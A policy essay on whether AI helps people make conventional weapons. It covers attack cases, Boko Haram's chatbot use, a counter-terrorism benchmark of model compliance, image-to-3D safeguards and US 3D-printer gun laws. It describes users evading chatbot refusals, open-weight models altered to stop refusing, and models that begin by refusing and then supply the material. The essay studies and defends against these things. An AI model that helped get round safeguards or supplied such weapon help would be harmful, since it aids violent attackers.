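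Several disputes over shootings have reached the courts. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. This resembles the argument that the information was available anyway, but a judge could accept OpenAI's view of the law without deciding whether ChatGPT had helped the shooter.

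No prosecution made public in 2026 appears to involve both AI help and a printed weapon. The closest example is a gun that Cody Wilson announced in October, which was not part of a crime. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* describes a single-shot weapon much like the pistol Wilson published in 2013. Wilson designed the new gun with an AI model trained on a large library of gun files. Landymore (2026), in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds*, calls it a working handgun. So AI seems to have contributed to a functioning weapon, but designs for that type of weapon have been free to download for thirteen years. The model may produce better designs later, particularly if experienced designers use it.

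### An armed group with AI specialists

The most detailed evidence of an organisation using AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both of the group's main factions used chatbots to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, design explosive devices, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* adds that fighters asked how to improve explosives carried by drones.

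Each faction had a specialist unit that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and ordinary fighters generally had to send it their questions. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. When a chatbot refused to answer, trained users found ways around the refusal or asked the trainers for help.

Former members credited AI with larger explosions and better-coordinated attacks. This is stronger evidence than a chat log, because they saw what happened next. But they were relying on memory, and the people who taught them to use AI could also have passed on their own experience of war. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

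One of the factions is Islamic State West Africa Province, which carried out only seven drone attacks in the first ten months of 2025. Whatever its members had learned about drones from AI, they were not yet using armed ones regularly. UN monitors found that terrorist groups used AI mainly for propaganda. They may well have underestimated how often this group consulted it, but they may still have been right to doubt that AI had transformed its capabilities.

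The table applies the four questions to these cases.

| Case | Help sought | Easy to find elsewhere? | Device built? | Evidence that AI changed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Quantities, purchases and the law | Mostly | Yes, but it did little damage | None public |
| Gun mount, January 2025 | Interpreting spoken commands | Yes | Yes, by the hobbyist | It added voice control, and there was no attack |
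| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Research on explosions | Probably | Yes | None that separates AI from the alleged accomplice |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | A manifesto and preparation | Probably | No, he used a knife | None public |
| New York subway, June 2025 | Making an explosive device | Unclear | Yes | Only the suspect's claim |
| Boko Haram, 2023 to 2025 | Weapons, explosives, tactics and drones | Partly | Yes | Former members' accounts, with no measurement |
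| Wilson's gun, October 2026 | Designing a gun | Yes, similar designs were free | Yes | AI shaped the design, but there was no crime |

### Why cases undercount use and a chat log doesn't prove uplift

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a longer list. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism or mass violence where someone used AI as an "operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

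The true number of cases is almost certainly higher. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only those who were charged. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) notes that security agencies often keep the details to themselves. Someone who runs a model on a home computer leaves no record with an AI company, and someone who asks a chatbot about weapons and then loses interest may never come to police attention.

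AI could still have made a difference in far fewer cases than those in which someone used it. The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where AI played some part, but many of the victims might have died even if the attackers hadn't used it. A log shows what a person asked, but not whether they followed the answer, whether the answer was right, or what they would have done without AI.

The number of plotters with chat logs can also rise when AI has no effect on their plots. In a made-up example, 100 people plan attacks each year and use chatbots about as often as everyone else. If the share of the population using chatbots rises from 20% to 60%, the number of plotters with chat logs will rise from 20 to 60. DW cites analysts who saw a notable increase in AI-assisted plots in 2025, and at least part of that increase probably reflects the growing popularity of chatbots.

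A more convincing log would show someone describing a failed attempt, getting a diagnosis, making a change and then succeeding. No public account of the lone attackers above describes such a sequence.

Rueben Dass, whose count of printed-gun cases ends in early 2024, told DW that isolated attackers used to get encouragement and advice from "virtual planners", members of armed groups who contacted them online. He thinks they now get it partly from chatbots. He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but doubts that this will make attacks more successful or much more numerous. Hadley worries more about long conversations, in which a chatbot can encourage a person and correct small mistakes. He may be right, but so far there is much better evidence on how often attackers use chatbots than on whether chatbots keep them from giving up.

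### What companies ban and what they measure

AI companies have two kinds of written policy that are relevant to weapons. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A frontier safety framework describes which dangerous capabilities the company will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them.

The usage policies are broad. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit terrorist use of their products. OpenAI also bans the use of ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use". In December 2026, 21 American prosecutors complained to AI companies that this wording is vague and doesn't mention firearms, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). A ban on developing weapons covers guns, so the missing word matters less than how well OpenAI enforces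 the rule. The prosecutors also want chatbots to refuse to help people build untraceable guns or modify firearms illegally. They want companies to refer serious threats to police, publish and audit their firearm policies, and have staff review high-risk conversations.

The frameworks are much narrower. Heath found that none of the three companies' frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified, and concentrated on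 set categories such as unconventional weapons and cyberattacks.

Companies do some testing outside their frameworks. Heath notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the types of content the company tests for, and that Anthropic's testers tried extremist scenarios on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither company defined extremism. Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

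The main AI laws and government programmes have much the same priorities:

| Rule or programme | What it covers | Conventional weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Unconventional weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Terrorism is not a separate category |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, with fines for breaking it | Depends largely on what the company's framework covers |
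| US testing agreements with AI companies | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Not a stated subject |
| Proposed US Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Yearly government reports on terrorist use of AI | Could cover them, but gives developers no duties |

Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A company whose framework makes no commitment on conventional weapons has none to violate, so the fines give it little reason to add one.

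Companies whose frameworks don't mention guns can still train models to refuse requests about them, and can ban customers who make those requests. But outsiders then have no threshold to hold the company to, and often no test result to check.

### Rare catastrophes or likelier attacks

The main reason for concentrating on unconventional weapons is the scale of harm they could cause. A gun or a drone bomb might kill dozens of people, while a biological weapon could in principle start a pandemic. Stelling and colleagues explain that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, so society can't rely on learning from accidents the way aviation did.

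The comparison depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI causes 100 extra conventional attacks a year that kill three people each, or 300 deaths a year. If AI also raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and the pandemic is the larger concern. If AI raises that chance by only 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and the conventional attacks are the larger concern. Experts can easily disagree by this factor of ten about events this rare.

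A practical argument supports the same conclusion. Hunters, gunsmiths, novelists and drone hobbyists all have good reasons to ask about subjects that also interest attackers. Fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a biological weapon, so refusing such requests does less harm.

Critics reply that people are more likely to misuse AI for conventional weapons than for mass-casualty ones. Every attacker discussed above used or sought a conventional weapon. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but she found that Boko Haram's actual use of AI remained conventional. Hadley argues that work on a hypothetical catastrophe takes time away from addressing a harm that is already killing people.

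His own project suggests that the choice is less stark. Tech Against Terrorism paid for its first test itself, and a large AI company could run a similar one without abandoning its work on biology. Developers also don't need to treat the two risks identically. Holding back a model because it can explain how a rifle works would make little sense, but a company could publish how often each new model gives usable help with conventional weapons, so that governments and customers could compare the results.

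### What Tech Against Terrorism found

The organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published on 1 July 2026, is the first meant specifically to measure this kind of misuse. It covers 23 downloadable open-weight models and four closed ones. According to DW, the researchers sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" information.

The testers applied a fairly demanding standard for "usable" answers. Hadley explains that they used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, they also considered whether the answer was accurate.

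But nobody tried to follow the answers, so the test measured the information provided, not whether anyone could make a weapon with it. Active Site's volunteers rarely completed all the laboratory tasks, even with unfiltered chatbots. The web-search baseline also leaves out the help people can get by asking experienced hobbyists.

The models fully refused 57% of the requests. If none of those refusals contained usable information, about three-quarters of the other responses did (32 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.74). In 15% of responses the model began by refusing but then supplied the material, so counting every response that opens with an apology as a refusal would make a model look safer than it is.

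Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about obtaining firearms, knives and similar weapons, or improvised chemical weapons. This fits the critics' complaint that companies have trained models mainly on the dangers they expected. The firearms figure covers requests about acquiring guns, so it may not apply to requests about printing them.

Models' compliance also depended on the purpose the user gave, ranging from 17% to 42% for requests with the same technical content. Some variation is reasonable, since a stated wish to kill people is a good reason to refuse. But a careful attacker won't reveal an intent to harm, and a model usually can't verify that a harmless explanation is true.

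DW's opening summary says that about a third of chatbots might help extremists, but the 32% refers to responses, not chatbots. It also isn't the chance that a typical user would get help, because most of the models were open-weight and the average gives each the same weight however many people use it. Two of them were versions that other people had altered to stop them refusing. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and every answer from those two was usable, the other 25 gave usable help about 27% of the time:

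(0.32 × 27 − 0.89 − 1.00) ÷ 25 ≈ 0.27

The altered models therefore don't explain most of the result. Among the unaltered models, Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral did worst. Whether a model was open or closed did not determine how it behaved before anyone altered it.

Tech Against Terrorism considers its figures a minimum. The test was in English and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. It allowed only one question and one answer, so a persistent person could probably get more, and it couldn't assess Hadley's worry that a chatbot might coach someone over weeks. It predates the leading models of late 2026, which may refuse more often but can also give better answers when they don't.

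An earlier test focused on popular products. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes hundreds of trials that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as teenagers planning violence and used the free versions of chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The figure in the title is a share of chatbots rather than answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 32%, but it does show that the problem isn't confined to obscure open models.

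### Safeguards for tools that turn pictures into objects

Image-to-3D tools, like chatbots, could help someone make a weapon. They use AI to turn a photograph into a digital shape, which a user can then print. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, tested six of these tools in May with pictures of simple weapons such as knuckledusters, components such as gun parts and lock-opening tools, and realistic replicas. They started with 114 images and made variations, for a total of 1,057.

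The tools usually reproduced the harmful features fairly well, scoring between 3.12 and 3.66 out of 5 on the clearest images. Commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28%. Liu and colleagues printed some of the best results, and a knuckleduster passed a strength test. A knuckleduster is much easier to make than a gun part, which has to fit other parts precisely and may have internal features that a photograph doesn't show. The team says it wanted to show that the risk exists, and doesn't claim that every output would work.

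They also searched three popular file-sharing sites for 83 objects, and found a broadly similar design for about 86% of them and a precise match for 42%. AI therefore adds most when someone needs an exact copy of an unusual object, and less for something like a knuckleduster, where almost any version will do.

No single safeguard worked well enough. Ready-made filters that check the uploaded picture caught at most 27.3% of harmful requests, because many dangerous objects look harmless in a photograph. Training the model to avoid harmful shapes worked with some systems but not others, and made harmless outputs somewhat worse. Filters that check the finished shape caught more, but often failed to distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones that resembled them.

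Combining the safeguards reduced harmful results to less than 1% but also blocked 11% of harmless requests. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, blocking 99 of them would also block about 11,000 harmless ones (0.11 × 99,900), or roughly 111 for each harmful one. The real ratio would probably be lower, since the team deliberately included confusing objects that most customers never upload. Still, a company that sells design tools would be reluctant to turn away one legitimate customer in 50, let alone one in nine. Printer-level detection has the same problem, because harmless prints also far outnumber harmful ones.

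A service could use the filters to flag suspicious requests for closer review instead of blocking them. This would annoy fewer customers, but someone would have to pay for the reviews and decide what to do about the worst cases.

Monitoring can prevent an attack only if someone acts on the warning, and chatbot companies already have to decide whether to alert police. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says that OpenAI did not alert police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting, although its safety team had recommended doing so. DW reports that British Columbia plans to sue the company for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by the 18-year-old who attacked a school there in February 2026.

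### Open-weight models

People can avoid any safeguard on a company's own service by using a different model. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, it can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Hadley writes that people can remove such a model's tendency to refuse without great difficulty or expense, and that altered versions circulate as freely as the originals. The two altered models in his organisation's test show that such versions may refuse few requests.

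A model's size gives some protection. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and is too large to run on home hardware. Someone with enough computers could still offer an altered version as an online service. Removing refusals can also make a model less capable, though Hadley says nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it would weaken Kimi K3.

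Hadley thinks an altered open model is close to ideal for terrorists because it is cheap, adaptable and private. Like other AI help, it would probably matter most for unusual devices that hobbyists have not already worked out. Specialised models are another way around commercial safeguards. Three years before its AI-designed gun, Wilson's group released a firearms chatbot without standard safety filters, according to the OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023).

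Even so, the known attackers have mostly used ordinary commercial chatbots. Livelsberger and the Pirkkala attacker used ChatGPT. Boko Haram had trainers, laptops and specialist units, but still paid for subscriptions and opened new accounts when it lost old ones. This is evidence that convenience matters even to organised groups, and that commercial safeguards affect many of the people they are meant to affect. The evidence is incomplete because people who run models privately are much harder to detect, and open models have improved since most of these cases.

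Commercial safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if experts can easily avoid them. Some attackers won't know how to switch to another model, and if Klempner is right about attrition, extra effort will make others give up. Account records can also help police, as they did in Las Vegas. Safeguards are likely to work worst against trained groups, which can share methods and try again after each refusal.

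Governments have fewer options with open models than with closed ones, which a company can withdraw. Anthropic had to do this temporarily under a US order in June 2026. Hadley does not want to ban open models, which he considers valuable for privacy, cost and national independence. He wants developers to try removing their models' safeguards before release and publish the results, and wants companies that host models for others to check customers who run altered ones at scale. Testing before release matters more, because it is the developer's last chance to decide against releasing the model. Checks by hosting companies would not reach someone running a small model on a laptop, but they could make the largest and most capable altered models harder to use unnoticed.

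## Laws and software that block files, printers and parts

Safeguards on AI systems don't affect designs that are already free to download or printers that people own. Legislators can act on those more directly, and in 2026 three US states passed laws about printed guns. Colorado punishes people who make them. New York also punishes some sharing of gun files and plans to ban the sale of printers that don't check for gun parts. California passed a similar ban, which may never take effect.

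### Where a law can act

A printed gun requires a maker, a file, a printer, and some parts or ammunition that the maker has to buy. Most makers get the file from a website. A law can apply to any of these.

| Control point | What a law can require | Who bears most of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker | A licence to make guns, or serial numbers on home-made ones | Hobby gunmakers, and the police who have to find offenders |
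| The file | No sharing, or no possession, with or without proof of bad intent | Designers, and researchers and journalists who handle files |
| The sharing site | Removing gun designs or screening uploads | Site operators, and users who lose harmless uploads |
| The printer | A check on every print job, or on every buyer | Manufacturers and everyone who buys a printer |
| Bought parts and ammunition components | Background checks, serial numbers or licensed dealers | Gun owners, hunters and dealers |

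The most common laws target the person who makes the gun. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) cites Everytown's count of eleven states that generally prohibit printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them. These laws don't burden people who print toys, but they depend on police finding the gun or its maker.

A check at the printer doesn't depend on catching anyone, but it applies to millions of harmless users. Checking buyers has the same drawback. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3562* (2025) would require criminal background checks for people buying printers that can make guns, which would delay many ordinary purchases and miss anyone without a disqualifying record. The bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

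### New York's law, step by step

New York put its measures in the state budget, which both houses passed on 21 May 2026. The governor signed it on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the printer mandate, which covers any machine that builds an object from a digital file or shapes one by removing material. CNC mills therefore count as printers, and the text makes no exception for factory equipment.

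Each machine must have "blocking technology", which stops a job from starting until an algorithm has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and conversion devices. Under New York's definition, a printer that can't complete the check must block the job, even if the file is for a toy, whereas a virus scanner normally lets a file through unless it detects a threat.

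The mandate takes effect in stages. The dates below are based on the assumptions that the time allowed began to run when the governor signed the law and that everyone uses all of it.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State agencies convene an expert working group | 90 days | August 2026 |
| The group recommends minimum standards | One year | August 2027 |
| The state publishes rules | Nine months | May 2028 |
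| The ban on selling printers without blocking technology begins | One year | May 2029 |

The state's criminal justice agency, its department of state and the State University of New York choose the working group. It must include experts in 3D printing, AI and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety. The group must recommend which blocking technologies are suitable, how well they must perform, and how to protect them from tampering.

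If the group decides the mandate is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. The law doesn't define "feasible", and the group's decision could depend on the definition. Recognising a few dozen known conversion devices is much easier than recognising every possible gun part.

The law also authorises a restricted state library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer manufacturers and software developers could use the library to build and improve their detectors.

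The sales ban is in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales and order restitution, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. The text also sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but applies it to a "gun industry member", a term from an earlier firearms law. An ordinary electronics shop may not qualify, so the fine could threaten printer sellers less than it first appears to.

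The ban exempts only buyers who have a state gunsmith licence, a federal firearms licence and written authorisation from the attorney general. The sections contain no exemption for schools, laboratories or manufacturers.

New York's new criminal offences, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, do not depend on the working group. Making a ghost gun or a major gun component is a class D felony. Knowingly giving gun-making code to someone who lacks both licences is a class A misdemeanour, unless the giver reasonably believes that the recipient won't misuse it or both of them are outside New York. Possessing such code is also a misdemeanour if the person intends to make a gun illegally or to pass the code to certain people, including anyone in the state without both licences.

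The possession offence does not repeat the exception for reasonable belief. On a literal reading, a researcher could lawfully send a file to a trusted colleague but commit a crime by holding it intending to send it. Prosecutors may never bring such a case, but the wording gives researchers reason to worry.

Existing printers will remain in use whatever the working group decides. At the 2025 rate of Chinese exports to the United States, about 6 million more printers will arrive between the signing of New York's law and May 2029. Only some will go to New York, but the state will already have many printers without blocking technology when the ban begins.

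### What California and Colorado passed

California's AB 2047 originally had firm deadlines. The June version would have banned any printer that lacked blocking technology or was missing from a state list of approved models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). 3D Printing Industry's *California Bill Targeting 3D Printed Firearms Passes Assembly* gives 1 March 2029 as the start date for an earlier version of the ban. The bill would also have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns, according to the California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

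Legislators removed the fixed date, the list and the new crime before the governor signed the bill on 26 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban depend on standards from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published standards for blocking technology. If the published standards show that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The ban begins a year later.

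If ASTM published a standard in time for the July 2027 check and the department used all of its 24 months, the ban would start in mid-2030. If the standard appeared just before July 2029, the ban might not start until mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban will probably never begin.

The act exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry and protects people who share gun files only to develop blocking technology. It sets no specific fine for selling a printer without that technology. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that existing machines are exempt, although the text makes no clear exception for selling one second-hand.

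Colorado's law, *House Bill 26-1144*, is simpler and has been in force since 1 July 2026. It bans knowingly using a 3D printer, CNC mill or similar machine to make a gun, an unfinished frame or receiver, a large-capacity magazine or a rapid-fire device. A first offence is a misdemeanour, and a later one is a felony. Federally licensed manufacturers and accredited gunsmithing courses are exempt, and the law does not cover props that can't work.

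An earlier version of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Three-Dimensional Printing Firearms & Components* (2026), also included offences for distributing gun files and for possessing them with intent to make or distribute guns illegally or to share the files. The final act contains nothing about files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says Colorado dropped that part because of concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

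### Laws on possessing gun files

Canada and the Australian state of New South Wales punish possession of gun files much more severely than New York does. In New South Wales, the Firearms Act makes it an offence to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or electronic milling machine, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person meant to make anything. People with the right licence are exempt, and someone who received a file unasked and took steps to get rid of it has a defence.

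Canada added its offence to the Criminal Code in December 2023. It applies to people who possess or access computer data for a gun in order to manufacture or traffic one, and to people who distribute the data knowing that someone intends to use it in this way. The maximum sentence is ten years.

| Place | Is having a gun file a crime? | Is sharing one a crime? | Maximum sentence for possession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
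| New South Wales | Yes, without proof of intent | Sharing normally involves possession | 14 years |
| Canada | Only with intent to make or traffic guns | Yes, if the person knows of the intended use | 10 years |
| New York | Only with intent to make a gun illegally or share the file with certain people | Yes, with exceptions | About 1 year |
| Colorado | No specific offence in the 2026 act | No specific offence in the 2026 act | None |

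A law like the one in New South Wales lets police act as soon as they find the file, before anyone prints a part. But it also covers curious people who would never have made a gun. Canada's version excludes them, but prosecutors need evidence of what a suspect planned to do. That evidence could now include the suspect's conversations with a chatbot.

American legislators have less freedom here because US courts protect speech strongly. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, notes that the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on gun kits in 2025 but did not decide whether code is more like speech or a gun part. The answer could determine how much of New York's file offence survives a challenge.

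The comparison shows what different countries are willing to punish, but not which approach works. Gun files were spreading around the world before most of these laws existed, and a national ban can't remove copies in other countries. The laws may have deterred some people from downloading the files, but that would be hard to detect in arrest figures.

### What file-sharing sites can do

A sharing site can check a design once, when someone uploads it. Blocking one upload of a popular conversion device could replace thousands of separate checks by printers. The site also receives the whole model, which makes comparison easier.

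Some sites have started to cooperate. In July 2025, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that Thingiverse, a popular site for printable designs, would use automated tools to find and remove gun files. Sites that exist to distribute gun designs have no reason to cooperate, so governments have to use the courts. California lets government lawyers sue people who knowingly distribute gun files, and in early 2026 the state was suing two websites, according to Fabbaloo's *New Colorado Bill Targets 3D Printing and CNC Manufacturing of Firearms*.

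Moderation on general sites is still incomplete. Liu and colleagues found rough matches there for most of the harmful objects they searched for. Stricter moderation would probably push some designs onto specialist sites, where determined people would still find them, but it could keep a teenager from coming across a conversion device while looking for something else.

### How detection software compares shapes

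Detection software turns a digital model into a description that a computer can compare with those of known gun parts. It flags the model if the similarity passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects.

Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, from 2026, tested four ways of making this comparison:

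- File hashing gives each file a digital fingerprint and finds exact copies of known files.
- A geometric signature describes how the object's surface would vibrate if someone struck it, much as a bell has its own set of overtones. The signature depends on the shape and not on how the file stores it.
- One AI classifier looks at a large sample of points on the surface.
- Another AI classifier looks at pictures of the object from many angles, in the way that software recognises things in photographs.

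The researchers used 28 conversion devices for Glock pistols and made many modified versions of each. They tested the detectors on about 4,000 device models and 1,000 models of harmless objects, including scanned household objects and mechanical parts.

| Method | Score (AUC) | Time per file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| AI classifier using pictures | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
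| AI classifier using surface points | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| File hashing | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen device as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless object. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The geometric signature missed two of the roughly 4,000 device models, a detection rate of about 99.95%, and raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless models.

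This is strong evidence that software can recognise known conversion devices, even in modified files, but much weaker evidence that it can do what New York requires. The detectors had to recognise only one class of part, while the law also covers frames, receivers and other major components. The Columbia team expects the same methods to work on those given more data. That is plausible for some, but larger parts come in more varieties, and some look more like ordinary objects.

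The test also assumed that the detector had the complete model, as slicing software does. The Columbia team calls slicing the easiest stage at which to check. A printer often receives only movement commands. New York's definition also covers these, but the team did not test them.

The detector raised no false alarms in 1,000 trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by a standard rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials. Columbia wants a rate below 1 in 10,000 for actual use. To demonstrate that, the detector would need to clear about 30,000 harmless models without a mistake, and those models would have to resemble what people print. The team acknowledges that it needs data sets 10 to 100 times as large.

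### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if gun parts are rare enough among print jobs. As an invented example, suppose people in a large state run 10 million print jobs a month, 100 of them for illegal gun parts, and the detector catches 99 of those 100. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless prints blocked | Gun parts blocked | Share of blocked prints that are gun parts |
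| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 10 | 99 | 91% |

At Columbia's target false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, about ten of every eleven blocked prints would be harmless. If every alarm went to the police, officers would mostly investigate people trying to print things like brackets and toys, and might learn to ignore the alarms.

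The same rate looks much better to an individual owner. Someone who runs 20 jobs a month would expect one false alarm about every 42 years. A print farm that runs 10,000 jobs a month would expect one a month. Many people might accept this rate if a false alarm only meant a refused print and they could quickly get someone to review it.

In practice, false alarms would be less evenly spread. If a company's product resembles a gun part, its printers might block the same job every time, while most owners would never have a job blocked. New York's rules could create a fast appeals process for such cases, but the statute does not require one.

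### Whether AI weakens file matching

The Columbia detectors recognise known designs and modified versions of them. The team says the detectors will miss an entirely new design that is not in the catalogue. Until recently, new designs came from a fairly small number of skilled people, and a state library could have added them as they appeared. AI could increase the number of new designs. Cody Wilson's group has already announced a gun designed with AI, and better CAD models will make it easier for others to produce their own designs.

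An AI-generated variant that keeps most of the original shape may still match the catalogue, so a good geometric detector could catch it. File hashing would probably miss it because the file is new. A working part with a different shape is the hardest for either method to catch, but it is also harder for an AI system to design, and someone still has to find out whether it works. The threat to file matching will therefore grow as AI gets better at original mechanical design, which is still one of its weaker areas.

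Detection is also easier because a conversion device has to fit a particular pistol and act on its mechanism, which limits how much its shape can change. Columbia suggests that future detectors could check whether a shape could work as a device, rather than whether it resembles a known one. AI might be well suited to this, but the benchmark did not test such a detector. The method that did best on known designs did not use AI.

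AI could help sooner by reviewing the alarms. In the invented example, software with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 blocks about 10,000 harmless prints and 99 gun parts. If a slower AI model then cleared 95% of the harmless prints and two of the gun parts, about 500 harmless prints and 97 gun parts would stay blocked. The share of correct alarms would rise from 1% to about 16%. But the model might be too large to run on a home computer, so people might have to send flagged designs to a company.

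AI also complicates laws about sharing files. New York punishes a person who knowingly provides gun-making code. If a model generates a file at a user's request, the developer may not know the file exists, and no sharing site is involved. The user could still be guilty of possessing the file with illegal intent, so the possession offence may cover AI-generated files better than the distribution offence does.

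### The case for regulating printers

Prosecutors and gun-safety groups argue that existing laws are too easy to ignore. A federally licensed dealer has to run a background check, but a child or someone with a felony conviction can make a frame on a printer without one. Samuel Levy of Everytown told Lieb that 3D printing is "the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns". 3D Printing Industry's *New York Bill Aims to Criminalize Online Sharing* reports that Bragg wanted to ban distributing files for conversion devices, which was legal in New York even though making the devices was already a felony.

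In July 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group of US prosecutors, asked the printer makers Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to put blocking technology in every printer they sell in the US. The group wrote that the risk created by the companies' products "is unacceptable", according to *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) in the trade publication Fabbaloo. Fabbaloo objects that desktop printers can make only some parts of a gun and that the rest come from kits. That is true of most American printed guns, but the printed part is often the one the law controls, and people can print an entire conversion device.

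Supporters of blocking don't need it to stop everyone. Barros Farrar writes that they are betting on friction, hoping that inconvenience will discourage most would-be makers. This fits the argument that people drop out as a project takes more effort, and the fact that kits became less common after pressure on their sellers. The evidence from kits applies only partly to printers, because a kit buyer needed a willing seller each time, while one printer can make many parts.

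Supporters also say that the laws leave room for ordinary users. Moms Demand Action, part of Everytown's network, says in *Leading the Way* that California's act focuses on future sales of consumer printers and gives manufacturers time to comply. But the act's definitions may reach further, as Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reported in August that legislators had widened the bill to cover industrial machines.

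### The case against

The printer industry's main objection is that blocking won't work. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the New York and California measures but called them "more of a political statement than anything else". NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, repeats some printing professionals' claim that blocking technology does not exist and cannot be built.

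Columbia's result shows that this claim is too strong, at least for known conversion devices. Even Stevenson (2026), a persistent critic, accepts in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws* that software could detect specific shapes, but considers blocking basically impossible because determined offenders would find ways around it. Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology was mature. Its opinion should carry less weight than a test because it stands to gain from a mandate.

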